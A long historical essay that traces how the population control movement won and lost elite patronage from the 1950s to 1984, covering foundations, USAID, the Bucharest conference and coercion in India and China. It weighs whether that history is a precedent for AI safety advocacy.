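# The population control movement's loss of elite access as a precedent for AI safety

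## The two movements and the claim that links them

At a United Nations conference in Mexico City in August 1984, the United States rejected an idea that American officials had promoted since the 1960s, that fast population growth keeps poor countries poor and that rich countries should help to slow it. A White House policy statement dated 13 July, now in the Reagan Library's *United Nations Population, Aid, Abortion (1)* folder, called population growth "of itself, a neutral phenomenon", which becomes an asset or a problem depending on economic policy and other conditions. It also said the United States would stop funding foreign private organizations that "perform or actively promote abortion as a method of family planning", a rule that became known as the Mexico City policy. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Population Team Has Changed Jerseys in Last Decade* (1994) said the country had "abruptly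 reversed decades of population policy". Many other governments did not follow. The United Nations' account of the meeting lists India, Indonesia, Kenya and Mexico among the developing countries that firmly backed family planning, and Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom among the rich countries willing to pay more for it.

The idea that the Reagan administration rejected belonged to the population control movement, a network of foundations, researchers, advocates and officials who had sought since the 1950s to lower birth rates, mainly in poor countries. They had won American support largely by persuading people at the top. Campaigners against the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) also focus much of their effort there, so they may face a loss like the one in 1984. Whether that precedent applies depends on why the population control movement lost and how similar the two movements are.

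### Who the population controllers were

The movement's best-known members were rich men, professors and a retired general. *Population-control movement* (Stevenson and Kähler, 2023), an encyclopedia entry, names the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations as the movement's major contributors. John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council, a research and grant-making body, in 1952. Hugh Moore, who made his money from Dixie Cups, mailed a pamphlet called *The Population Bomb* to ten thousand prominent citizens in the late 1950s. William H. Draper Jr., the retired general, had run the European Recovery Program and took the case for population control to two presidents.

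Their central claim was economic and relied heavily on a 1958 book about India by Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover. A family with many children spends more of its income on raising them and saves less, which reduces private investment and slows growth. *Thirty years of ‘strange bedmates’* (Senderowicz and Nandagiri, 2025) describes how this reasoning contributed to fears that overpopulation would cripple the economies of newly independent countries, and how the Cold War then helped expand the budgets.

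The population control movement also drew early eugenicists, who wanted fewer births among people they thought unfit, and later activists, who feared overcrowding and the exhaustion of natural resources (Iceland 2026, *Why has low fertility become a polarized issue?*).

Population control and birth control advocacy had different goals. Most feminists who supported birth control believed that a woman should choose when to have a child, while population controllers wanted to lower the birth rate. The two causes are easy to confuse, partly because they often involved the same people. Margaret Sanger, the American feminist who opened clinics and founded the American Birth Control League in 1921, also helped organize a 1927 population conference at which eugenicists called for the sterilization of the "unfit".

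If a woman has four children, knows all about contraception and wants two more, a birth control advocate has nothing left to do for her, but a population controller still sees the additional births as a problem.

Family planning supplies contraception and advice to people who want them. This woman could use it whenever she changed her mind, whatever the motives of the clinic's funders. Population controllers funded clinics because they expected them to lower birth rates, and feminists supported the same clinics because they gave women a choice. Some population controllers thought clinics were not enough. The demographer Kingsley Davis asked why governments should not limit each couple to two births and penalize a third, and he complained that the "Population Establishment" would reject this as compulsion. He was right that the establishment opposed compulsion. India and China used coercion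 for a time, but as Iceland recounts, most demographers and private organizations did not support it.

The dates below run from the founding of the Population Council to the Cairo conference, where the movement's stated aims changed. The dates of the last two conferences come from the organizers' documents, United Nations (1984) for Mexico City and United Nations (2024) for Cairo.

| Date | Event | Source |
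|---|---|---|
| 1952 | John D. Rockefeller III founds the Population Council | Stevenson and Kähler |
| 1954 | Demographers meet in Rome for the first UN World Population Conference, a largely academic event | Senderowicz and Nandagiri |
| 1958 | Coale and Hoover publish their study of India; President Eisenhower appoints Draper to chair a committee on military aid | Stevenson and Kähler |
| 1961 | The new United States Agency for International Development (USAID) begins to support family planning research | Senderowicz and Nandagiri |
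| 1965 | By this year the Johnson administration is funding population programs through USAID | Stevenson and Kähler |
| 1967 | UN Secretary-General U Thant sets up the trust fund that becomes UNFPA, the UN population fund | Stevenson and Kähler |
| 1969 | President Nixon calls population growth one of the gravest challenges to human destiny | Senderowicz and Nandagiri |
| 1973 | The Supreme Court decides *Roe v. Wade*; Congress passes the Helms Amendment, which limits the use of foreign aid for abortion | Stevenson and Kähler; Senderowicz and Nandagiri |
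| 1974 | Governments meet in Bucharest and divide over whether population programs or economic development should come first | Stevenson and Kähler |
| 13 July 1984 | Date of the White House policy statement that calls population growth neutral | Reagan Library |
| 6–14 August 1984 | Governments meet in Mexico City | United Nations |
| 1993 | President Clinton takes office and reverses the Mexico City policy | Stevenson and Kähler |
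| 5–13 September 1994 | Delegations from 179 states negotiate a 20-year program in Cairo that puts reproductive health and women's rights at its center | United Nations; Senderowicz and Nandagiri |

### Elite access and elite dependence

Elite access is the ability to reach, and be heard by, people who control government policy or large budgets. Draper had this access when Eisenhower picked him to chair the committee on military aid, and Moore urged him to use the post to study population. In his report, Draper favored foreign aid to limit fertility, but Eisenhower disavowed it. Draper then approached President Kennedy, who suggested that private donors, especially the Ford Foundation, pay instead.

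Draper twice got a president's attention without getting a policy. Influence means that the people who listen also act. The movement had influence by 1965, when the Johnson administration was paying for population programs.

Surveys can detect public approval even where no movement exists. In the 1950s researchers asked women about their contraceptive knowledge, attitudes and practices, and found that most would have had smaller families if they could. This was useful evidence for the population controllers, but the women had only answered an interviewer's questions. They did not know one another, and no politician had to fear how they would vote at the next election.

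An organized constituency is a group of voters or members who act together on an issue. An established organization can create one even after the issue has reached the legislature. *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) gives an example from the campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance program for the elderly. Older people presumably needed help with medical bills all along, but they became a political force only after the bill had reached Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that they were not complaining. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, then organized them.

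McCarthy and Zald used the Medicare case in a larger argument about why movements arise. They were willing to assume that there is always enough discontent, and that what varies is the money, labor, facilities and legitimacy available to organizers. Sociologists had mostly assumed instead that movements arise when people feel aggrieved enough. McCarthy and Zald separated a movement's adherents, who believe in its goals, from its constituents, who supply its resources. Some constituents stand to gain if the movement succeeds, and they called those who don't "conscience constituents". Population control relied almost entirely on conscience constituents, since Americans paid to change how many children people had in India. McCarthy and Zald mention the "population control movement" in passing as an example of a broad cause.

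Patronage is money and standing that a movement gets from wealthy donors or governments rather than from its own members. McCarthy and Zald expected it to matter more as societies grew richer, because more organizations form when sympathetic outsiders have more to spare, even if the intended beneficiaries have nothing to give. They also saw two drawbacks. Conscience constituents, who support a movement without standing to benefit from it, are "fickle" because people with money to give tend to care about many causes and can switch between them. And an organization made up only of such people has trouble explaining how it can speak for beneficiaries who are not members. McCarthy and Zald offered these ideas as hypotheses, illustrated them mostly with American organizations of the left, and described their theory as partial.

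Standing can matter as much as money to a movement. Elkind (2015), in *How Foundations’ Field-Building Helped the Reproductive Health Movement Change the International Population*, studied 8,103 grants that five large foundations made between 1990 and 2005, and interviewed foundation staff. She found that besides making grants, foundations introduced activists to officials, lobbied governments and lent credibility to the people they backed. Before the Cairo conference, three of the foundations intervened to get women's health advocates critical access to the United Nations.

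In 1986, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied how patronage affected the American civil rights movement by comparing newspaper reports of protests with records of who funded which organization. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, they found that protest came first and outside money followed. Donors favored moderate organizations, which steered the movement in a moderate direction, though some donors deliberately supported militants. Funding declined after 1973, when disruption had died down. The population control movement seems to have developed in the opposite order, with foundation money in place before most Americans had heard of the problem. The civil rights findings therefore fit it imperfectly, but they illustrate how donors can leave when their own reasons for giving weaken.

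A movement depends on elites when it would lose most of its money or influence if a few patrons or officials turned away. A movement can have a major patron without being dependent. For example, a federation with a million paying members and one large foundation grant could survive losing the grant. A movement might also depend on elites for influence but not for money.

Dependence describes a movement itself, while political opportunity structure describes the features of the surrounding political system at a given time, such as who governs and which allies are available, that make success more or less likely. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, credits Peter Eisinger with the first explicit use of the concept, in a 1973 attempt to explain why some American cities had riots and others did not. Doug McAdam gave the idea its best-known application in his 1982 book on the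 civil rights movement. He argued that Black Americans had long had grievances, but that a mass movement became possible only when conditions changed. The collapse of the Southern cotton economy, migration to Northern cities and a decline in lynchings made organizing less dangerous and made Black voters more valuable to politicians.

The concept has a known weakness: almost anything can count as an opportunity. Meyer quotes a warning, from an essay he wrote with William Gamson, that it could become "a sponge" that soaks up everything around a movement. McAdam (1999), in *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*, later criticized scholars for neglecting threats, which can also lead people to act. He also criticized them for writing as if a change in the political system compelled people to mobilize, when people must first interpret the change as a chance or a danger.

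McAdam and Eisinger were also writing about outsiders, whereas the population controllers were insiders. Meyer summarizes Charles Tilly's point that groups with routine access to the authorities rarely protest, because they have easier and more direct options. The same reasoning suggests why people who can get a meeting with a president might never build an organized constituency.

### AI safety advocacy and the argument from 1984

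AI safety advocacy is the organized effort to get governments and companies to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, meaning computer systems that can write, program, plan and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Advocates fear that someone will use such a system to make a biological weapon or attack essential infrastructure. Many also fear that a system more capable than the people in charge of it will pursue aims those people did not intend and be impossible for them to stop. They include academic researchers, the staff of nonprofit organizations that rely heavily on philanthropic money, and some employees of the companies that build the systems. They ask for independent tests before release, legal duties on developers and agreements between governments, and some want a halt to the most powerful systems altogether. Like the population controllers, they are asking officials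 to act before the worst of the predicted harm has happened.

Anyone who takes 1984 as a warning to these advocates is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The population control movement depended on elites for its money and influence.
2. That dependence explains its loss.
3. AI safety advocacy depends on elites in the same way.
4. No difference between the two cases breaks the inference.

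If all four hold, AI safety advocates should expect a similar loss of elite access when the few people they rely on change their minds or leave office.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. Testing the premise that the population movement was dependent mostly means finding out who funded it and who listened to it. The claim that this dependence explains the loss is causal and harder to establish. It implies that the same movement, with the same ideas, would have kept its position if it had had a large organized constituency. The White House gave other reasons in its July statement, including that population programs without sound economic policies had not worked and that abortion and coercion had no place in family planning. "Loss" is also imprecise, since the same officials promised to keep funding voluntary family planning.

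The premise about AI safety has two parts. One is that its advocates depend on a few people, and the other is that those people are similar to the ones the population control movement depended on, with similar reasons to stay or leave. The first could be true even if the second is false. A general who needs a president to put money in the aid budget is in a different position from a researcher who needs a company to delay a product.

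The last premise is that the two movements have no relevant differences, so listing similarities cannot establish it. A single difference that bears on why the population controllers lost would defeat it. The fact that one movement dealt with births and the other deals with software is not relevant by itself. It would become relevant if, for example, voters came to feel the harms of AI in their own lives and organized around them, as very few Americans ever did around birth rates in India.

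## How foundation money became government policy

In 1952 the population control movement had a few rich backers and no support from any American government program. Twenty years later USAID had about $125 million a year for population programs abroad. Foundations first paid for training and research in demography, the statistical study of populations. Advocates then used the demographers' authority to present lower birth rates as sound economics, and people whom officials already trusted made that case to the White House and Congress. Once the government agreed to pay, it soon spent far more than the foundations had.

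Sociologists call the early part of this work field-building. Elkind takes the idea from a 2007 study by Tim Bartley and applies it to the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations. A foundation that builds a field helps create the experts, university centers and conferences through which people come to see a problem in the same way, rather than only paying an existing group to campaign. Bartley also noted that a foundation can help start a field but cannot control who enters it later.

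### Paying for a science

The historian Emily Merchant's *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World* traces private support for American demography to the 1920s. From 1928 the Milbank Memorial Fund, a public health charity in New York, sponsored the discipline's professional association, its first journal and its first graduate program, the Office of Population Research at Princeton. Milbank's leaders hoped for evidence that birth control would reduce poverty. In 1944 the Rockefeller Foundation replaced Milbank as the Princeton office's largest funder.

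The trustees of the big foundations would pay for statistics but were wary of birth control. According to Sharpless (1995), in *World Population Growth, Family Planning, and American Foreign Policy*, their caution frustrated John D. Rockefeller 3rd, who set up the Population Council as a separate body with a small group of scholars and activists. One of them, Frank Notestein, the head of the Princeton office, later became the Council's president. Officially, the Council supported research on populations and reproductive biology, but Sharpless writes that it also had the unofficial purpose of convincing academic, government and cultural elites that population growth was close to a crisis.

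Ford began funding the Council in 1954 and over the next two decades gave it more money than it gave any other institution. Sharpless puts Ford's pledges for work on fertility control at more than $54 million between 1960 and 1970, and the Rockefeller Foundation's donations at more than $15 million by 1968. Much of the money went to universities. Fellowships attracted students who might have studied something else, and universities added courses to teach them.

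One grant also tended to create the need for another. In the late 1950s the Rockefeller Foundation offered to pay the Johns Hopkins school of public health to train population specialists, and urged the school's leader to visit Pakistan's new family planning program. The visit led to trial projects there, which the school needed more trained people to run. Rockefeller declined to pay for them, but Ford financed a new division.

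The foundations used the same method abroad, because they thought heads of state in poor countries would listen to their own scientists more readily than to Americans. Mercedes Concepcion, a Filipino statistician, attended a seminar that the Population Council sponsored in 1955 and then took a Council fellowship for a doctorate at the University of Chicago. Ford established a population institute at the University of the Philippines in 1964 and made her its director. Four years later President Ferdinand Marcos asked her to run a government committee on population. The committee recommended that the state provide family planning, and Marcos signed the policy into law in 1971.

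### Turning a pamphlet into a study

American officials and bankers heard the economic argument for population control before anyone had done the research to support it. In a 1954 pamphlet, Hugh Moore warned that too many births would cause poverty, which would lead to communist revolutions and then nuclear war. He produced it with Ellsworth Bunker, a former ambassador, and Will Clayton, a former under secretary of state, and they mailed it to people they knew in business, philanthropy and diplomacy. The State Department's school for diplomats assigned it to students.

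Eugene Black, the president of the World Bank, became convinced that loans to countries with fast-growing populations would be wasted. He couldn't send their leaders a pamphlet about American interests, so he asked Notestein to write one that presented population control as good for their own countries. According to Merchant, Notestein replied that he couldn't, because he had no evidence that fast population growth prevented economic development. Most developed countries had seen their populations grow substantially as they developed. Black then arranged a World Bank grant for the Princeton office to produce the evidence, and the grant paid for Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover's 1958 book on India.

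Coale and Hoover ran a simulation because they did not have decades of Indian data. Coale projected India's population thirty years ahead under several possible birth rates, and Hoover projected the economy for each one. They measured success by income per person. They assumed that smaller families save more and that additional people would produce too little to make up for the increase in population. Given these assumptions, halving the birth rate made income per person 40 percent higher after thirty years than it would otherwise have been.

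The simulation compares two possible futures for India. Income per person could rise in both, and the simulation shows only how much faster it would rise with fewer births if the assumptions hold. Advocates claimed more, and by 1967 Coale himself was citing the study as evidence that high fertility was "an impediment if not a total barrier" to development.

### Carrying the case into government

When Eisenhower appointed William Draper to lead a committee reviewing military aid, Moore sent Draper a copy of the pamphlet for every member and told him about Coale and Hoover's book. Draper stretched the committee's mandate to include economic aid. With help from Moore and from Robert Cook of the Population Reference Bureau, a private group that publicized the issue, he wrote a short section on population for the 1959 report, which some members objected to including. The committee recommended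 that the United States help countries plan for rapid population growth if they asked.

Eisenhower disavowed only this part of the report. The American Catholic bishops had announced that they would oppose any government program to promote birth control. PAI's *Once Upon a Time* (2025) adds that Eisenhower agreed with Draper about the economics but didn't want to divide the country just before the 1960 election, in which the Democrats nominated a Catholic. PAI is an advocacy organization that counts Draper among its founders, so it has some reason to present Eisenhower as a secret ally. Merchant says only that Eisenhower may have privately considered population growth a threat to national security. Eisenhower later changed his public position. In 1964 he and Harry Truman became co-chairmen of an honorary council for Planned Parenthood, and in 1968, seven years after leaving office, he said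 of his earlier refusal, "The facts changed my mind".

Eisenhower's science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, had disliked the refusal because he thought the president was letting religion decide a scientific question. After leaving the White House in 1961, he organized a National Academy of Sciences study of world population, which the Population Council paid for. According to Merchant, Kistiakowsky decided in advance that the study would endorse Draper's recommendation, and the panel did little more than repeat Coale and Hoover's results. The Academy published the report in 1963 and urged the government to support the Council's work.

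President Kennedy had earlier told Draper to try private donors, but he was eager to show that he listened to scientists and did not take orders from the Vatican. In December 1962 his administration supported United Nations birth control assistance to countries that asked for it, and in April 1963 he announced that the United States would offer such help itself.

Moore and Draper wanted larger sums. They bought full-page newspaper advertisements, some addressed to the president and others urging readers to put pressure on their representatives. Merchant credits the campaign with much of the later growth in USAID's budget. In 1965 Senator Ernest Gruening and Representative Morris Udall introduced bills to make population control overseas a duty of the State Department. Both men were associates of Moore and Draper, so it is hard to tell how much pressure from readers contributed to the bills.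 Gruening also held hearings that ran until 1968, with 120 witnesses. Many of the most important witnesses came from the foundations and the organizations they supported, and Elkind notes how well their arguments fitted together. They sounded to members of Congress like independent experts who agreed, although many had the same patrons.

### The government's money

According to PAI's *Cents and Sensibility*, USAID started its first population and family planning program in 1965 and had provided a total of about $10.5 million by 1967. Congress then began to earmark money for population, with $35 million for fiscal 1968 and $50 million for fiscal 1969. Twelve Democrats and six Republicans had sponsored the original Senate bill that gave population its own section in the foreign aid law.

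The House vote of 298 to 32 in December 1970 shows how broad the agreement was, but it concerned a different program. The bill authorized $382 million over three years for family planning services and research inside the United States. One of its sponsors was George H. W. Bush, then a congressman from Texas, who later kept the Mexico City policy as president.

Sources disagree about how fast the foreign program grew after that. PAI says annual spending first passed $100 million in fiscal 1974. Merchant and Reimert Ravenholt, who ran the program, both give nearly $125 million for USAID alone in 1972. If they are right, USAID's population budget for that one year was far larger than the total of about $69 million that Sharpless counts from Ford and Rockefeller in the 1960s.

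The founders also helped create an international donor. In 1969, after lobbying by Rockefeller, the UN trust fund for population became the UN Fund for Population Activities (UNFPA) and began helping governments start family planning programs. PAI gives Draper much of the credit too. It puts the American share of the fund's early budget at up to 40 percent, whereas Merchant says the United States paid for most of it.

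The movement now depended on members of Congress. In his testimony to a House committee, *Population Program Assistance*, Ravenholt (1979) called the earmarks "indispensable" and said that without them there would have been no program. He particularly credited Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. After Fulbright lost his seat in 1974, the budget for fiscal 1975 fell to $100 million. Ravenholt blamed Otto Passman, the chairman of the House subcommittee on foreign aid spending, who he said was angry because USAID had refused money to one of his constituents. Ravenholt was defending his budget, but if his account is even roughly right, one congressman with a grudge could take away a fifth of the money, and the movement had few voters with whom to threaten him.

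### Ravenholt's flood of contraceptives

Ravenholt, an epidemiologist, directed USAID's population work from the mid-1960s until 1979. He attributed falling birth rates to three things: a couple's need to limit births, their means of doing so and their knowledge of both. Need alone could lower birth rates, as it did in the United States during the Depression, when contraceptives hardly improved, and in Bangladesh after the crop failure of 1974. But he thought that in most poor countries many couples already had the need and lacked the means and knowledge. He concluded that USAID should get contraceptives into a country first, without waiting for schooling, pensions or better health care to make people want smaller families.

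The strategy became known as "inundation", a word that Ravenholt attributed to the government of Pakistan. By the time of his testimony, USAID was sending out a little more than 100 million monthly packs of pills a year and had supplied 1.7 billion condoms since the program began. He insisted that this was too little. The pills were enough for 9 or 10 million women, in countries with about 300 million couples of reproductive age, and the condoms came to fewer than six per man. Only about $162 million of the first billion dollars he had spent had gone to contraceptives and related supplies such as surgical equipment.

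Ravenholt was just as single-minded about delivery. Duff Gillespie, who later headed USAID's population work, writes in the Population Reference Bureau profile *Reimert T. Ravenholt, USAID's Population Program Stalwart* that he treated "no" as a word only he could use. If a government refused help, he paid private organizations to work there. If doctors kept contraceptives in clinics, he paid for distribution in villages or sales through shops. Staff visiting a country that banned contraceptives were to pack one suitcase of clothes and one of contraceptives. His office also developed new products. USAID lists among its achievements a pack with 21 hormone pills and seven iron pills, which made oral contraception easier for women who could not read.

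James Scheuer, who chaired the House committee and supported family planning, told Ravenholt that wherever he went in poor countries, people complained about Americans offering contraceptives separately from other health care. They concluded that Americans wanted fewer foreigners and did not care about their health. Ravenholt replied that nearly all his programs already worked with maternal and child health services. He added that some Catholic opponents favored merging the two to hide the birth control, and that some fully merged programs had reached fewer than 3 percent of couples after eight or ten years.

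Critics also raised a medical objection. Mother Jones' *Bangladeshi Baby Blues* (1979) pointed out that breastfeeding suppresses ovulation in most women and that taking the pill irregularly while breastfeeding may bring fertility back early. Many Bangladeshi women took the pill irregularly because of its side effects. Henry Mosley, a Johns Hopkins professor who had studied the program, worried that it could raise the number of births. Ravenholt answered that "as long as they're taking the pills, they can't get pregnant", which did not address women who kept stopping the pill.

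### Whether the evidence justified the campaign

Merchant mainly argues that the idea of overpopulation came from businessmen, philanthropists and diplomats, not demographers, and that demographers never gave population control more than ambivalent support. She relies on the papers of Moore, Coale, Notestein, the Rockefellers and the Population Council, on United Nations files, and on interviews with demographers.

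Notestein is her most important case. During the Second World War he and Kingsley Davis, then his colleague at Princeton, argued that imperialism kept colonies poor by lowering death rates while holding back industry. They recommended independence and development aid, and expected birth rates to fall as countries modernized. Social scientists connected with the Rockefeller Foundation expressed doubts about this in letters from the summer of 1944, the year the foundation made its first grant to Princeton. Within a few years Notestein was arguing that population growth itself kept farming societies poor. Davis changed his position in 1948, when he began accepting money from a conservation foundation whose founder had written a bestseller about overpopulation.

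The timing suggests that the money changed minds but doesn't prove it, and Merchant writes only that Notestein was "likely" responding to the foundation's doubts. Her account of his reply to Black comes from interviews that Coale gave in 1979 and 1988, which are weaker evidence than a letter would be. She has better evidence about the 1963 Academy report, for which she cites letters from August 1962 between Notestein and an Academy official.

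Sharpless gives a different explanation for the demographers' change of mind. Censuses after the war showed populations in Asia, Africa and Latin America growing faster than Europe's ever had, and without the industry that had accompanied growth in Europe. Modern medicine had cut death rates, and by the mid-1950s many demographers doubted that birth rates would fall soon enough. They had reason to be alarmed, since the UN's population office had thought in 1951 that the world was highly likely to have three billion people before 1980, and the world passed that number as early as 1960.

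Both explanations could be partly true. The new data showed that populations were growing quickly, and Merchant's objection is strongest on the separate question of whether that growth was making countries poor. Foundations also didn't have to change anyone's mind, because they could decide which questions to fund, and students who wanted fellowships would choose their topics accordingly. Some demographers still publicly disagreed with the popular campaign. Coale and Notestein both rejected the claim that population growth was the main cause of pollution, which had grown much faster than population.

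### Whether people wanted what the movement offered

Defenders of the movement can reply that the quality of the economics matters less if millions of women wanted contraceptives anyway. Ravenholt told Congress that about half of married women of reproductive age in the developing world wanted no more children, and that demand for sterilization usually exceeded what clinics could provide. The first claim came from the World Fertility Survey, which he had set up, so it was hardly independent evidence. It could still be right, and Gillespie writes that the survey grew into perhaps the most valuable source of health data on developing countries. The evidence of demand at the clinics is better, because Scheuer, who was criticizing the program, said that he too had seen lines at clinics in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

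The Population Council's surveys were less reliable. By 1970, researchers had carried out about 400 surveys of contraceptive knowledge, attitudes and practice in at least fifty countries, many of them alongside programs to promote the intrauterine device (IUD). Typically, an interviewer told a woman that some couples nowadays do something to avoid having too many children and asked whether she generally approved. Interviewers sometimes explained what the questions meant and steered women toward a usable answer. The Council then presented the results to governments as proof of demand. Merchant thinks real demand was almost certainly lower than the surveys suggested, but probably higher than the Council had expected.

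Some governments wanted help too. A committee of the Indian National Congress under Jawaharlal Nehru supported state birth control in 1935, and India announced its own program in 1951. The officials and middle-class reformers behind such programs often intended them for the poor rather than for themselves. Before independence in 1947, middle-class advocates in India had concentrated on getting contraceptives for their own use, and afterward they turned to the poor. So the movement met a real demand, which came partly from women who wanted contraceptives and partly from elites who wanted other people to use them.

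### What the money did not build

Because foundations provided the vast majority of its budget, the Population Council never needed members. The nearest thing to a mass organization was Zero Population Growth, an advocacy group with members. Millions of Americans shared the fears of its first president, Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist whose 1968 book, *The Population Bomb*, borrowed the title of Moore's pamphlet. The book sold more than two million copies and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than twenty times, according to a historian of American population debates writing in The Conversation.

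The group is an exception, but it came too late to explain how the movement won government support. By 1968 USAID had been running its program for three years and Congress had already passed the first earmark. Public alarm may well have helped the budget grow after that. Ehrlich also wanted different policies from the people who had won the money. He thought family planning far too weak a remedy and, unlike most of the establishment, was willing to consider compulsory sterilization. He blamed population growth for smog and riots at home as well as hunger in India, so some of his followers had a personal stake that Moore's correspondents lacked. The same historian calls the book's effect fleeting and says it may even have harmed the movement.

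The movement also didn't have much of a base in the countries where it worked. Its allies there included ministers, Western-trained demographers and private family planning associations. Some governments, such as India's, had their own reasons to continue their programs. Elsewhere, even programs with a law and a staff could rely on foreign donors. The program that Concepcion's committee recommended in the Philippines got most of its funding from USAID and UNFPA, and USAID supplied most of the country's contraceptives as late as 2004.

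## Why support weakened before 1984

During the 1970s the population control movement came under attack from governments in poor countries, opponents of abortion, and economists who rejected its central claim. Such attacks can rally a movement's supporters, and funding for family planning abroad kept rising while critics on the left and the right denounced it. But in the same years some of the movement's own patrons cut their grants or publicly changed their minds about what it should be doing, which left fewer supporters to defend it. Both the attacks and the loss of patrons came before Ronald Reagan took office in 1981.

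### Bucharest, 1974

In May 1973 about two dozen experts met at the Rockefeller Foundation's villa on Lake Como to discuss foreign aid for family planning. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, no women attended and only two participants came from poor countries. Bernard Berelson, the president of the Population Council, told John D. Rockefeller 3rd afterward that a "backlash" seemed to be emerging. Critics were complaining that the movement had oversold population control as a cure for social ills, neglected general health care and tried to "buy development cheaply". Even so, some participants expected the 1974 United Nations conference to produce a worldwide agreement.

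The American government wanted that agreement to include numerical goals. A U.S. State Department paper on the preparations lists goals for reducing population growth among the changes the delegation would seek "subtly rather than blatantly". William Draper, by then the American representative on the UN Population Commission, wanted a birth rate target for every country. The Population Council's demographers, who advised the commission, wanted governments to promise only to make contraception widely available (Merchant, 2022, *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*).

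When governments met in Bucharest in August 1974, a coalition of Latin American, African and Eastern European delegations objected to the whole population control approach. They argued that global inequality kept poor countries poor and that population growth had little to do with it. China and the Vatican joined them. Many of these governments wanted the New International Economic Order, a program to give poor countries better terms of trade, which the UN General Assembly had adopted that May. Karan Singh, India's health minister, supplied the slogan "development is the best contraceptive", meaning that people have large families because they are poor, so births will fall once incomes, health and schooling improve.

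Some of the hostility was a response to several leading American advocates who, Sharpless notes, had argued publicly at home that voluntary programs might not be enough. Their view was never official policy, but it confirmed the fears of Asian, African and Latin American governments that their people would be the targets.

Delegates added more than 300 amendments to the draft plan. The final text contains no demographic targets (United Nations, 1975). It bases the solution of population problems on "above all, socio-economic transformation" and makes population policy the sovereign right of each nation. Merchant concludes that the conference rejected both American proposals, Draper's targets and the Council's promise of contraception. This overstates the rejection of the Council's proposal, because the plan also gives couples a right to the "information, education and means" to decide how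 many children to have.

The movement lost the appearance of consensus at Bucharest, but it kept the support of most governments it worked with. Senderowicz and Nandagiri report that by 1976, 95 of 150 governments directly supported family planning programs, 17 supported them indirectly and 10 tried to limit them. Over the next decade more governments accepted family planning, often at the urging of aid agencies.

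### Rockefeller's speech

Rockefeller, the movement's founder, unsettled its leaders more than the hostile delegations did. In his speech at Bucharest, he asked for a "deep and probing reappraisal" of population work and for "new and urgent attention to the role of women". Berelson's draft of the speech had focused on reducing birth rates. Joan Dunlop, a women's health advocate whom Rockefeller had hired as an adviser in 1973, thought the draft ignored power, poverty and the views of poor countries. She wrote the final version with Adrienne Germain, a Ford Foundation program officer who was already critical of Ford's approach.

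Germain argued, as Elkind tells it, that family planning programs were failing mainly because of sexism and because their managers cared about nothing women needed except contraceptives. Feminists also complained about safety. Beginning in 1972, USAID shipped unsterilized Dalkon Shields, a type of IUD, to 42 developing countries, although companies could not distribute them in that form in the United States. The devices reportedly came with ten inserters for every hundred and one set of instructions for every thousand, and many clinics could not sterilize equipment properly. USAID replied that childbirth was more dangerous for the women than the device. Many feminists still credited the agency with giving women contraceptives they had never had before.

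Frank Notestein, Berelson and Oscar Harkavy, who ran Ford's population program, were dismayed by the speech. Sheldon Segal, the Council's head of medical research, felt Rockefeller had sold them out. Dunlop recalled in the Population Reference Bureau's *John D. Rockefeller 3rd, Statesman and Founder of the Population Council* (2000) that many people who had worked on contraceptive methods took the speech as a personal rejection, and that she had warned Rockefeller they would.

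Rockefeller had not cut off any money. At a meeting with the Council's leaders that September, he was so careful to say he still supported them that Dunlop worried he would seem to be retreating. But Berelson soon resigned, officially because of ill health, though the Rockefeller Archive Center thinks the quarrel probably contributed. In 1976 Rockefeller and Dunlop chose George Zeidenstein, a self-described feminist from Ford's office in Bangladesh, to run the Council, against the advice of Berelson and Harkavy. Dunlop had told Rockefeller that a few men "control all the money and the ideas" in the field, which was also why she could change its direction by persuading only one of them.

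### Force in India and China

Less than a year after Bucharest, India's government began to contradict its own slogan. Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, declared a state of emergency in June 1975 and suspended constitutional rights. India already paid men who had vasectomies, gave small families advantages in housing and schooling, and could deny maternity leave or other benefits to families with more than two or three children. During the Emergency, officials began using these incentives as threats, and then used force. They could enlist anyone in a community who had authority over others. In April 1976 Karan Singh himself announced a tougher national policy, which allowed states to pass compulsory sterilization laws.

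Indian official statistics show about 8 million sterilizations in the fiscal year 1976–77, roughly three times the previous year's total. They don't show how many people consented. Voters removed Indira Gandhi's government in March 1977, and resentment of the sterilization campaign was one of the main reasons in northern India.

The Indian government ran this campaign and paid for most of its own family planning program. It had begun to turn away Ford's Western consultants in the early 1970s. But the World Bank and Sweden were paying for clinics and training in parts of the country, and it is hard to separate money for a clinic from the operations that doctors perform there. Foreign advisers had also spent two decades telling Indian governments that the birth rate was among their most urgent problems. They had not asked for forced sterilization, but they had helped create the sense of emergency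 that officials used to justify it.

China's program began in 1979, five years after its delegates criticized the West at Bucharest for ignoring inequality. The government limited families to one child, or two in some circumstances. Officials forced women to have abortions and sterilizations, and some parents killed or abandoned newborn girls. At the campaign's height in 1983, Chinese health statistics recorded more than 20 million sterilizations and about 14 million abortions, including both voluntary and forced procedures.

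USAID had no population program in China, but in 1980 UNFPA committed $50 million over several years to work there, such as the 1982 census, demographic training and contraceptive production. UNFPA did not pay for abortions. But the United States was a major contributor to it, so an American opponent of abortion could still object that his taxes were supporting an organization that helped China's program.

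Senderowicz and Nandagiri describe how conservative politicians linked opposition to abortion with opposition to forced sterilization. China was a more useful example for American conservatives than India had been, because the Chinese government was forcing women to have abortions as well as sterilizations, and was still doing so when Reagan ran for a second term. The abuse in India was mainly sterilization, and it ended in 1977.

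### The opponents of abortion

The abortion dispute reached the population movement before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*. In 1969 President Nixon told Congress that population growth was a grave challenge, and in 1970 he appointed a Commission on Population Growth and the American Future, with Rockefeller as its chairman. Its members disagreed about abortion, but a majority recommended that the law allow it on request. Nixon rejected the commission's recommendations, and Rockefeller was drawn into a public argument about abortion at home. The population controllers had access to the president and wrote the official report, but they could not persuade him on an issue that divided voters.

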